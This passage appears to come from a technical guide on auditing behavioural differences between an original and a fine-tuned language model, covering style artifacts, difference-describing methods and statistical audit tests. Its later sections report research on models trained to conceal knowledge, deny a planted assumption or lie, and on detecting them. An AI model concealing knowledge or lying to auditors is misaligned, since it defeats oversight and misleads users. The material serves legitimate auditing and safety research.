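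Another way to limit style is to choose tasks that leave little room for it. Modarres and colleagues' classifier, trained on other prompts, identified the model 95% of the time from arguments and advice but only 36% of the time when the task was to rewrite a given passage. But such tasks may leave just as little room for the target property.

### Rewriting by a third model

To remove style more thoroughly, the evaluator can have a third model rewrite every answer from both versions, then train and test a new discriminator on the rewrites. The evaluator shouldn't tell the third model which version wrote an answer. Modarres and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to change wording and sentence structure throughout, preserve every claim, number and qualification, and keep each answer within about 15% of its original length.

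The table shows that paraphrasing lowered the word-based classifier's accuracy by 12 points, but lowered the accuracy of the classifier that uses length, layout, punctuation and repetition by only four. This supports the suspicion that some of the accuracy in Sun and colleagues' paraphrase test came from layout. Also removing formatting, capitals and punctuation brought the second classifier's accuracy down to 23.1%. An evaluator who wants to rule out format therefore has to remove it explicitly.

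Rewriting can also erase real differences. Modarres and colleagues compared a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model with a smaller one distilled from it (trained to imitate it). The layout classifier told them apart 99.4% of the time. Without formatting and punctuation, it had little left to use except length and repetition, but its accuracy was still 98.4%. Full paraphrase cut its accuracy to 73.1%. Perhaps one model tended to repeat itself and the paraphraser removed the repetition, though Modarres and colleagues don't say so. If so, the rewriting hid a loss of fluency that a user would have noticed.

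The same could happen to a target property. A rewriting model with safety training might soften dangerous advice, correct a false claim or refuse to rewrite the answer. Softening would make the modified model look harmless, while refusals would give the discriminator an easy new cue. The evaluator should measure the target property before and after rewriting, for example by having a judge count harmful answers in a sample. If the count falls from 40 to 10, low accuracy on the rewritten text doesn't show that the modified model is harmless.

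### Reading the weights of a word-count classifier

The other controls test cues that the evaluator has already thought of. An evaluator can find new ones by training a simple classifier on word counts. Sun and colleagues counted single words and two-word phrases in each answer, giving less weight to those that appear in many answers, and trained a logistic regression on the counts. It identified which chat model wrote an answer 85.5% of the time. The regression's weights show which words and phrases count most towards each model. "Such as", "certainly" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. Among the open models, "let me" and "know if" pointed to Gemma.

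If the phrases with the largest weights in a comparison of two medical models are of this kind, the evaluator should suspect that the classifier relies on style. If they include "double the dose", the classifier may be relying on the target property, and the answers that contain the phrase are worth reading.

The weights can also reveal traces of how developers prepared their data. Suzuki and colleagues did the same for six base models from different developers. The strongest clues included heading marks for Mistral, the words "Category" and "External" for Pythia, and "XXXX" for Sarashina2, which often replaces personal information such as phone numbers.

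But the word-count classifier's weights explain only that classifier. In the six-model comparison, it scored 49.2% and a neural network scored 85.0%, so the network must have used much that single-word counts don't capture. For the versions of one small model that differed only in training order or starting weights, the two kinds of classifier scored within a few points of each other, and the word-count classifier's weights would probably have been a better guide to what the network used. Word counts are also a crude record of meaning, since two sentences can give opposite advice with exactly the same words, as in "Take more if it hurts, but never double the dose" and "Double the dose if it hurts, but never take more".

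### Why the accuracies can't be subtracted

The results of these controls can't be used to divide the discriminator's accuracy into a share for each feature. For example, if it scores 90% with everything and 80% without length, that doesn't mean length accounts for 10 of the 40 points above chance. The table shows why. **All the numbers are invented.** In each case, the answers are long or short, bulleted or plain, and formal or casual.

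| Invented case | One cue only | The other two cues, without it | All three cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cues always agree | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The cues vary independently | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Only the combination differs | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the top row, an answer is either long, bulleted and formal or short, plain and casual. The original model writes the first kind 80% of the time and the modified model 20%. Removing any one cue doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy, because the other two carry the same information. Measuring each cue by how much accuracy drops without it would therefore suggest that none of the three matters.

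In the middle row, each cue indicates the right model 80% of the time, independently of the others. With all three cues, the classifier takes a majority vote and is right 90% of the time. With two, it is right 80% of the time, because it has to guess when they disagree. Removing any one cue therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points. These three drops add up to 30 points, although the cues together raise accuracy by 40 points, from 50% to 90%.

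In the bottom row, the original model's answers always have exactly one or all three of the cues "long", "bulleted" and "formal", and the modified model's answers have none or exactly two. Using only one or two of the cues doesn't help the classifier tell the models apart. Subtraction therefore credits each cue with 50 points, for a total of 150, although the three cues together add only 50.

In practice, cues overlap heavily. In Modarres and colleagues' study, four groups of features used separately raised accuracy above chance by about 40, 48, 68 and 54 points, a total of roughly 210, but using them all together raised it by only 69. Extra cues can even make a real classifier less accurate, because it has more to learn from the same number of examples. When the researchers compared two releases of DeepSeek-V4, accuracy was 68.3% with words alone and 66.7% with all the features.

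A measure based on information avoids part of the problem. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much a given kind of classifier can learn about the label from the input, and compares versions of the input with different attributes. This measure reflects the classifier's confidence as well as whether its decisions are correct. In the middle row of the invented table, one cue gives 0.28 bits of information about which model wrote an answer and two cues give 0.46 bits, even though accuracy is 80% in both cases. The two cues together still give less than the sum of what each gives alone, which is 0.56 bits.

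It is safer to report the accuracies side by side and state what input each classifier received. If a length-only classifier scores 50% on matched answers and the full discriminator scores 70%, length alone doesn't explain the result, but the evaluator can't attribute the 20-point difference to the target property.

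## Describing in words what has changed

An evaluator who has a list of telltale words must still work out what they have in common. A language model can help by reading answers from both versions and writing a short description of how they differ, such as "The second model gives shorter answers and leaves out warnings". Another language model, the *judge*, then uses this description to guess which version wrote each new answer. If it does better than chance, something in the description matches a real difference.

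The test is needed because a language model asked to describe a difference will nearly always describe one, even when both sets of answers came from the same model. A description that passes the test is in effect a discriminator whose rule people can read.

### From collections of text to pairs of models

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed the method for any two collections of text. They showed GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the second collection differed. They gathered 60 suggested descriptions this way. A second model then judged which text fitted each description better in 400 random pairs, each containing one text from each collection.

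The system was tested on 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference. In 76% of cases, at least one of its top five descriptions matched or nearly matched the human one. In another 13%, the best description was correlated with the true difference but meant something else, as "people need shelter" might for a collection of texts about earthquakes.

Sometimes the system's description of a dataset was better than the accepted one. Several research groups had used one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is what the dataset's creators had collected.

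Zhong and colleagues chose the five texts by training a classifier on the two collections and picking from the texts it was most confident about. An evaluator who already has a discriminator can use it the same way to find the answers most worth describing. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) let users state the kind of difference that interested them, and used separate texts for suggestions and testing.

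*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pairs of language models. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to the same prompts and suggests scales on which they differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two judges decide which answer in each pair is higher on each scale, and a simple classifier uses these decisions to predict which model wrote which answer. The system then looks for new scales in the pairs that the classifier got wrong. When it compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier's accuracy rose from 69% after one round to 80% after three. With ten scales fixed in advance, accuracy was 72%.

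A description can only contain differences that the proposing model detects. Dunlap and colleagues compared their system's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. The system found most of the same differences but missed two, one of which was that ChatGPT may make up facts. They attribute the misses to the proposing model, which is a GPT model. They also warn that running the system again can give different scales.

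### Testing a description on new answers

Pope and colleagues designed their version for comparing a model before and after a change. It has six steps:

1. Sort the prompts into groups by topic, and set some prompts in each group aside for testing.
2. Have both models answer the prompts under the same settings.
3. For each group, show a language model 20 answers from each version. Have it describe the difference in at most 100 words, paying more attention to content than to style.
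4. Show a judge the description and one new answer with its prompt, but not which version wrote it. The judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. Repeat this for 80 to 400 new answers, half from each version, and compute the AUC of the scores.
6. Keep the descriptions whose AUC is significantly above 0.5, allowing for the number of descriptions tested.

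Grouping the prompts helps the method find differences that appear only on certain topics. Pope and colleagues also test each description on prompts from the other groups. If a description's AUC is high in its own group and near 0.5 in the others, the difference is probably specific to that group's topic.

The allowance in step 6 matters because testing 135 descriptions at the usual 5% cutoff would give about seven false alarms if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of M with

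(i / M) × 0.05

The procedure ranks the descriptions by p-value, smallest first, and accepts every description up to the last one whose p-value is below the limit for its rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted descriptions should then be false alarms. With 135 descriptions, the limit is 0.0004 for the smallest p-value and 0.015 for the fortieth smallest.

### Thirty-six planted personas

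Pope and colleagues first checked the method on changes they had made themselves. The original model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the modified version added an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. They used 36 personas, with four runs for each. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Every persona had its own group of prompts, but when testing a persona, the researchers counted only the 35 groups written for the others.

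On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. Another language model then judged whether each description named the planted persona. At least one description did in every run, and on average 65% did. The rate was 88% for wanting to influence the world but only 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, probably because the model given this persona tended not to adopt it.

"At least one of 35" is a generous standard, since one mistaken match would satisfy it. When two of the researchers checked 60 descriptions by hand, they agreed with each other on 77%; one agreed with the language model on 83% and the other on 77%. The 65% is therefore more informative than the perfect record. The planted changes were also much easier to detect than most real ones.

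The descriptions that did not name the persona usually mentioned related but less specific traits, and they still had a mean AUC of 0.90. An evaluator can therefore have a description that separates two models very well and still not know what changed.

### Three real changes

The study then turned to three models that other methods had changed:

- *Reasoning distillation*: Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems before it answers. The researchers removed the reasoning and compared only the answers.
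- *Factual edits*: Llama-3-8B before and after ten edits with ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by altering the model's weights directly.
- *Unlearning*: Llama-2-7B and a version trained to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three collections: statements about personality and values; openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs; and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

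| Change | Personality statements (135 descriptions) | Wikipedia openings (50) | Misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten factual edits | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

These counts don't show how many separate things changed, because many descriptions repeat each other. The 108 descriptions of the distilled model mostly repeat that it kept to the subject, described itself as an AI without personal goals, and rejected harm and deception more consistently than the original. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these values from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with human feedback. That is plausible, but they had no matched control, so training on any assistant's answers might have had a similar effect.

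The descriptions captured changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. On statements about narcissism, the distilled model's probability of agreeing rose by only 0.04. But the original model bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements, while the distilled model analysed them step by step, and a description of this difference had an AUC of 0.90.

The factual edits had stranger effects. Two of the ten changed where someone was living when he died, one to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the other to Tajikistan. After the edits, the model often described actors as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards, with connections to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.88 on prompts from the same group and 0.56 on others. In other groups, the edited model turned a poetry reading or a sports award into a story about political dissent, sometimes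 in Belarus, which none of the edits mentioned. The yes-or-no scores for the 135 personality categories moved by only about 0.015 on average.

Pope and colleagues think the edits spilled over into other subjects. The match between the edited places and the new themes supports this, but repeating the experiment with edits about, say, Peru and Kenya would be a much better test. The edited model also turned many prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, which they suspect it learned from the question format of the edits. They found some signs that it had become more willing to justify deception or harm, but these differences were slight (AUCs around 0.6).

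### Zero out of 135

No description of the unlearned model passed on the personality statements, while about ten passed on the Wikipedia openings. There, the unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing word, or got people's roles wrong. None of the accepted descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the method found damage from the unlearning without finding what the model had been trained to forget. (A later section covers other evidence on how unlearned models differ.)

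The zero result is good evidence that the method doesn't find differences where there are none, though a null comparison, which the study doesn't report, would have been cleaner. It is weaker evidence that the model's expressed values hadn't changed, because with 400 judgements per description and 135 descriptions, the first to pass needs an AUC of about 0.60. The ten descriptions that passed on the Wikipedia openings averaged 0.59. They could pass because that test corrected for only 50 descriptions, and because the threshold falls as more descriptions pass.

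So the test could have missed a difference as faint as those in a few personality categories. A faint difference across all of them is less likely, since all 135 descriptions had a mean AUC of 0.50.

The result also depends on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two other judges. For the unlearned model, their usual judge, an open Qwen model, accepted ten descriptions across the three collections, while GPT-5-nano accepted two and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted one. A poor judge, like a poor classifier, mainly misses real differences, so the ten were not necessarily false alarms. But an evaluator who had used only Gemini would have concluded that the unlearning had almost no side effects.

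### A description can predict the source without explaining it

Passing the test means that the judge could use the description to tell which model wrote new answers to that kind of prompt. Pope and colleagues caution that a description that passes may still be partly false, or may not accurately explain why the models differ.

The descriptions tend to combine several differences, because each extra clue can help the judge. An invented example is "The modified model writes shorter answers, sounds less friendly and gives riskier medical advice." This description could pass because of length alone, so the evaluator should split it into three claims and test each one on new answers. Even then, an unfriendly tone may sway a judge looking for risky advice, so someone still has to read the answers the judge scored as risky.

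Shortening a description can change how well it works. Pope and colleagues condensed some of theirs to one sentence and retested them. The short version of the narcissism description had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for the full version, so the judge had probably been relying partly on details that the summary left out. The researchers also had a language model summarize all the accepted descriptions as a list of themes. This list is easier to read, but they leave testing the themes for future work.

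This method can miss rare behaviour at both stages. If a new behaviour occurs in 3% of answers, there is only a 12% chance that the 20 answers shown to the proposing model include it at least twice. Even a perfect description of it would probably fail the test, because only about six of the 200 new answers from the modified model would show the behaviour. That gives a p-value of about 0.016 if the judge ignores everything else.

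### How often a description applies, and how often it is right

Kempf and colleagues use a judge that can answer "neither". It sees both models' answers to a prompt in random order, and decides which one fits the description better or whether the description doesn't apply. They then compute two numbers:

frequency = pairs in which the judge chose an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which it chose the right model's answer / pairs in which it chose an answer

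Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy in a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues show that very different descriptions can get the same score. A description that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. A discriminator that followed either description, and guessed at random when it didn't apply, would be right on 55% of all pairs. Yet the first could describe a rare and dangerous behavior, and the second a slight preference for longer sentences.

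They compared two ways of producing descriptions. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar items, and the language model sums up each group. The other adapts a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. A single "reader" model processes the answers of both models being compared, and the features active more often for one of them become the basis for descriptions. Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with their method than with language models alone, at between an eighth and a half of the cost.

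Both methods used answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and the judge tested the descriptions on another 500. The table shows four descriptions of the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The last column shows how accurate a discriminator would be across all pairs if it used the description when it applies and guessed otherwise. It is calculated here from the other two figures.

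| The fine-tuned model ... | Frequency | Accuracy | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 86.5% |
| makes up or misstates facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 58.3% |
| gives advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against good practice | 17.2% | 96.5% | 58.0% |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 51.7% |

Of these, length separates the models best and harmful advice separates them worst. The token counts given earlier show that the length difference is real, but the harmful advice is more worrying.

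The 3.4% is 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the right model in all 17. A judge that was guessing would do that less than once in 100,000 tries. The evidence for a rare behaviour can be this strong because the judge sets aside the 483 pairs to which the description doesn't apply, much as a direct count of the behaviour would.

The third description, from the autoencoder method, applied five times as often as the fourth because its wording is broader. It presented the harmful advice mainly as oversimplified or overconfident. One possible reason is that, according to Jiang and colleagues, the company that published this autoencoder had removed many of the features related to harm. The method also failed to report that the answers had become shorter.

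Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate from 1 to 5 how interesting each description would be if true. The description about "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice scored 2.67, below the 3.33 for the one about made-up facts. An evaluator who read only the top-rated descriptions might have missed the most serious one.

A simple text search provided a check on the judge's frequencies for two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge found that the preview release used more tables in 11.4% of pairs, close to the difference of about 13 percentage points between the search's table counts given earlier. The search also confirmed a rise in mathematical formulas, from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change. Most descriptions were less reliable here than for the fine-tuned models. Average accuracy was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder, compared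 with over 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned models.

### A planted assumption that both methods missed

The Gemma model that assumes its user is female comes from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers suited to a woman. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender, and mixed in ten times as many ordinary conversations. On two-choice questions where the right answer depends on the user's gender, the original model did no better than chance, while the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when told the gender.

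As mentioned earlier, Kempf and colleagues didn't find this assumption with either method. The descriptions that the methods did produce held up on new prompts:

| Description | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model gives shorter, less detailed answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| The fine-tuned model makes up facts | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| The fine-tuned model repeats itself | 13.6% | 94.1% |
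| The original gives more structured explanations | 86.8% | 97.9% |

These results are excellent by the standards of this section. The first description alone would be enough to identify the right model in about 89% of pairs. All four describe real side effects of the fine-tuning. An evaluator who didn't know about the planted assumption would have had no reason to keep looking.

The researchers then investigated what had gone wrong. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model assumed the user was a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts likely to bring out an assumption about gender. The researchers sampled 200 more answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models, and two judges checked whether the answers assumed a female user. The rate was below 7% for both models and, if anything, slightly higher for the original. A larger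 search, which found 513 promising prompts among 19,855, also showed no significant difference.

So the planted behaviour hardly appeared in the answers, and a trained discriminator would have missed it too. Even the promising prompts may have differed from the questions used in training. The examples that Kempf and colleagues print are requests for travel articles about Morocco, not personal questions. For one of these requests, the fine-tuned model addressed the reader as a woman in about 30% of its answers and gave neutral safety advice in the rest.

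The judge that both methods relied on might have missed the behaviour even if it had been more common. Two of the travel articles recommended modest dress, "especially for women", in almost the same words, but the judge classified only one as assuming a female user.

Better prompts might have exposed the assumption, but choosing them seems to require knowing what to look for, and these methods are meant to work without that knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to include many personal questions about clothes, health, money and relationships. The answers could reveal assumptions about a user's age or job as well as gender, so the evaluator wouldn't have to guess which one the model had learned.

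An evaluator with more access to the models can also compare the probabilities that they give to each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this, and the probabilities can shift even when the written answers look the same. The comparison doesn't always produce an interesting description, though. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the points where the two Gemini releases differed most in their next-token probabilities, they mainly found differences in formatting, such as one release using heading marks where the other used bold type. They conclude that nobody has yet tested methods based on outputs alone thoroughly enough to rely on them as the only check in a safety audit.

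## Testing a fine-tuned model for one particular behaviour

An evaluator who is worried about one particular behaviour doesn't need to search for every difference between two models. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may only want to know whether it has become abusive. The company can score both models' answers for abuse and compare the original model's scores with the fine-tuned model's. If nobody knows how to score the behaviour, the evaluator can train a discriminator on other models that have it and apply the discriminator to the new model.

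### Betting on the scores

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned the scoring approach into a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Like the e-value procedure described earlier, it multiplies pieces of evidence together, but it looks only at scores and never at the text. For each prompt, the evaluator takes these steps:

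1. Get an answer from the original model and one from the modified model.
2. Give each answer a score between 0 and 1 for the behaviour. The program that does this is the *behaviour function*. Call the original's score b and the modified model's score b′.
3. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, which has trained only on scores from earlier prompts. Its output is always between −½ and ½, and it has learned to give high values to scores typical of the original and low values to scores typical of the modified model.
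4. Compute the *betting score*, S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. Multiply the accumulated *wealth* by S. The wealth starts at 1.
6. Declare a change if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Otherwise, retrain φ with the new scores included and go on to the next prompt.

The names come from gambling. The test treats the network's predictions as bets on which model produced which score, and the winnings can grow large only if the two models' scores differ.

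Suppose the behaviour function gives 1 to abusive answers and 0 to all others. The original model is abusive in 2% of its answers and the modified model in 10%, independently of each other. The network has learned to output 0.3 for a harmless answer and −0.3 for an abusive one, and the tolerance is zero. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.6 when only the modified model is abusive (9.8% of prompts), shrinks to 0.4 of its value when only the original is (1.8%), and otherwise stays the same. On average it grows by about 3% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 100 prompts, not counting those used to train the network.

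The tolerance ε allows for changes too small to matter. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the betting score averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds as it does for other e-values.

In the example, if the network's outputs must stay within ±0.3, the distance is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.048. A tolerance of 0.02 raises the number of prompts needed from about 100 to about 310. With a tolerance of 0.04, the wealth shrinks on average, even though the true distance is larger than the tolerance. The proof that the test eventually detects a change assumes that the bets stay profitable after the tolerance is deducted, which isn't true at 0.04. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the change is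 within the tolerance.

### Toxicity and translation

For the main experiments, Richter and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to undo their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 samples and no tolerance, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the Llama versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

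The researchers also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and describing code. Mean toxicity rose, and the model from one of these groups was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, which was how far toxicity scores moved when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run of 4,000 samples. They also tried higher tolerances, up to 0.076, the distance between the original and the version trained to refuse less. Detection rates fell as the tolerance rose, until the results were consistently negative, so the test's result can depend on the tolerance chosen.

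In the translation experiments, the behaviour function was BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a reference version. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance they found between Llama with and without worked examples in its prompt. They then compared Llama without examples to Aya, a model built for many languages.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
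| Llama3, simple prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Llama3, with examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result for Llama3 (simple prompt) and Aya | change detected in nearly all runs after 100 samples | no change detected in up to 600 samples |

In the larger pair, Aya's score was more than 1.5 times as high as Llama's, but this was considered acceptable because adding examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect.

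Another odd result is that the Llama with 70 billion parameters scored less than half as much as the one with 8 billion. The larger model is unlikely to be the worse translator. The researchers note that Llama3 models sometimes misread the instruction or added text in English, and either would lower BLEU. The test probably compared, in part, how well each model kept to the format.

### What the scorer measures

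The test depends on the quality of the behaviour function, though some scoring errors do little harm. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rate. A scorer that is consistently too strict or too lenient also does little harm, because the network can learn to work with the distorted scores.

An error that affects one model more than the other is much worse. If fine-tuning makes a model quote more film dialogue, and the scorer mistakes swearing in quotations for abuse, the test will correctly detect a change in the scores even if the model is no more abusive than before. The 5% limit on false alarms only covers differences in scores that arise by chance. Richter and colleagues similarly warn about weak proxies, meaning scores that are merely correlated with the behaviour. They also say that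 designing a score for deception or deliberate underperformance is still an open problem.

The test responds to changes in either direction, so it would also flag a model that has become less toxic. The evaluator has to look at the scores to see which way they moved. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger will usually be absent from the sampled answers, whichever scorer is used.

A judge can also find the behaviour in models that don't have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared models trained to have a hidden behaviour with controls that lacked it. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing out the behaviour, took 100 answers from each model with each method, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the model had shown it. The rates of positive judgements were indistinguishable between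 the two groups. Without the controls, an auditor could have taken every positive judgement as evidence of the hidden behaviour.

Scorers can also become unavailable. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically, and criticise researchers' dependence on a single company's tool. Once a scorer is gone, evaluators have to score both versions with a different tool to compare them, so they need to have kept the original model's answers and not only its scores.

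### Learning from models that have the behaviour

Hidden knowledge is particularly hard to score because a model that conceals what it knows gives the same "I don't know" as a model that never knew, and the auditor may not know which subject to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether concealment detectably changes a model's answers on other subjects.

The experiment used versions of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-12B that pretended to know nothing about one of five topics: athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. Some were trained to do this, and others were told to in the prompt. These versions and the original models all wrote short stories unrelated to the topics. A classifier with a billion parameters then learned to tell the pretending models' stories from those of the original models.

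In the easy setting, the classifier was trained on stories from the model being audited. In the realistic setting, it was trained only on stories from other models that conceal other topics. For example, the classifier for auditing a Llama that conceals athletes was trained on stories from Mistral and Gemma models that conceal the remaining four topics. Chance is 50% in both settings.

| Source of the concealment | Easy setting | Realistic setting |
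|---|---|---|
| Further training | over 96% | over 95% |
| Prompting | at most 73% | mostly no better than chance |

Ashok and colleagues summarise these results as 98% accuracy for concealment by training and 63% for concealment by prompting. The 63% probably comes from the easy setting, because the classifier mostly failed in the realistic one. If so, the gap is wider than the 35 percentage points between these figures.

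An accuracy of 63% on single stories might still be useful, because the researchers propose judging a model by the majority of its stories, which raises accuracy. But an auditor can't use the easy setting in practice, because it requires labelled stories from the suspect model with and without the concealment. Pooling stories doesn't help where the classifier is at chance on single stories.

The paper is inconsistent about how far its detectors generalise. Its related-work section says they can generalise to unseen models and topics, but its abstract says they don't do so reliably. The results support the broader claim only for concealment that was trained into the model. The realistic setting also changes the model and the topic together, so when the classifier fails on a prompted model, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

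Classifiers failed on larger models, even in the easy setting. Ashok and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, each prompted to conceal knowledge. Every classifier gave all the test stories the same label, so its accuracy was at chance, and larger classifiers did no better. In a series of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, prompted concealment became harder to detect as model size increased, while trained concealment remained easy to detect at every size.

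The trend makes it plausible that large models leave fainter marks. However, a classifier that always gives the same label has learned nothing, which could also happen because its training failed. The known-answer checks described earlier would help to distinguish these two explanations. Above 70 billion parameters, the researchers tested only prompted models, so the result does not cover concealment by training at that size.

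They also asked ten computer-science graduate students to do the same task as the classifier. After studying labelled examples from the same Llama3-8B models, each student judged ten stories per method. Their accuracy was 70% for concealment by training and 64% for concealment by prompting. Each figure is based on only 100 judgements, so the six-point gap could easily be luck. The students also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, they scored 21.5 for training and 3.4 for prompting. The classifier was clearly better than the students at recognising the trained models, but no better at recognising the prompted ones, where its accuracy was 63%.

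### Did clumsy writing give the trained models away?

Ashok and colleagues argue that the difference arose because further training damaged the models, making them less fluent and more repetitive, while the prompt left their writing mostly intact. They support this with two measurements, given here as averages with standard deviations. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and they interpret a higher value as less fluent. A *trigram* is a run of three words or tokens, so a repetitive text has fewer different ones.

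| Concealment by | Perplexity | Different trigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.57 ± 5.48 | 228 ± 121 |
| Prompting | 4.01 ± 3.95 | 314 ± 195 |

The differences go in the expected direction, but they are small compared with the spread. If both measures were roughly normally distributed, the best single cutoff would tell the two kinds of concealing model apart about 59% of the time using perplexity and 64% using trigrams. The classifier reached 98%, so it must have used more than these two averages.

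The perplexity and trigram figures also compare the wrong groups, because the classifier had to tell concealing models from their originals, and the paper gives neither figure for the originals. A shorter story contains fewer different trigrams even without repetition, so the trigram count may partly reflect length.

The explanation may still be right. One could easily test it by training classifiers on repetition and length alone, as in the section on artifacts, or by checking whether the full classifier also flags a model that harmless fine-tuning has made clumsy. Ashok and colleagues did neither. Their "honest" examples all came from the original models, before any fine-tuning, so every example from a fine-tuned model was also an example of concealment. A classifier that detected only recent fine-tuning could have scored 98% and transferred well to new models and topics without learning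 anything about concealment.

### Lie detectors on new models

Ashok and colleagues also tried a lie detector developed by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which uses a model's answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions to predict whether the model has just lied. They trained a version on the answers of several original and concealing models, then tested it on Llama3-70B, which was not in the training data. It classified the unmodified Llama3-70B as a concealer.

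This is only one false alarm, and the researchers had applied the method to a task it wasn't built for, since none of the models had told a lie beforehand. But this kind of mistake matters in an audit. Perhaps the large model answered differently from the smaller originals in the training data, and the detector could assign only two labels.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors more systematically, including one of Pacchiardi's type. All four worked fairly well on models prompted to lie, and across 31 models they worked better on more capable ones. The concealment study showed the opposite trend. The tasks differ, though, because these detectors examine a model that has just lied about a fact, while Ashok and colleagues' classifier was given unrelated stories.

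The researchers then applied the detectors to 13 models that had learned through training to lie. Typical balanced accuracy for the three detectors that use internal activations or token probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The fourth, a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, kept an accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they really believed, which made the judge's task easier.

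Before evaluators can measure how well a detector transfers, they need to be sure that the test models have the behaviour in question. If a lie detector doesn't flag a false statement, the detector may have failed, or the model may not have been lying. A model trained to deny something may just have learned to repeat the denial. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

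### Are test models too easy?

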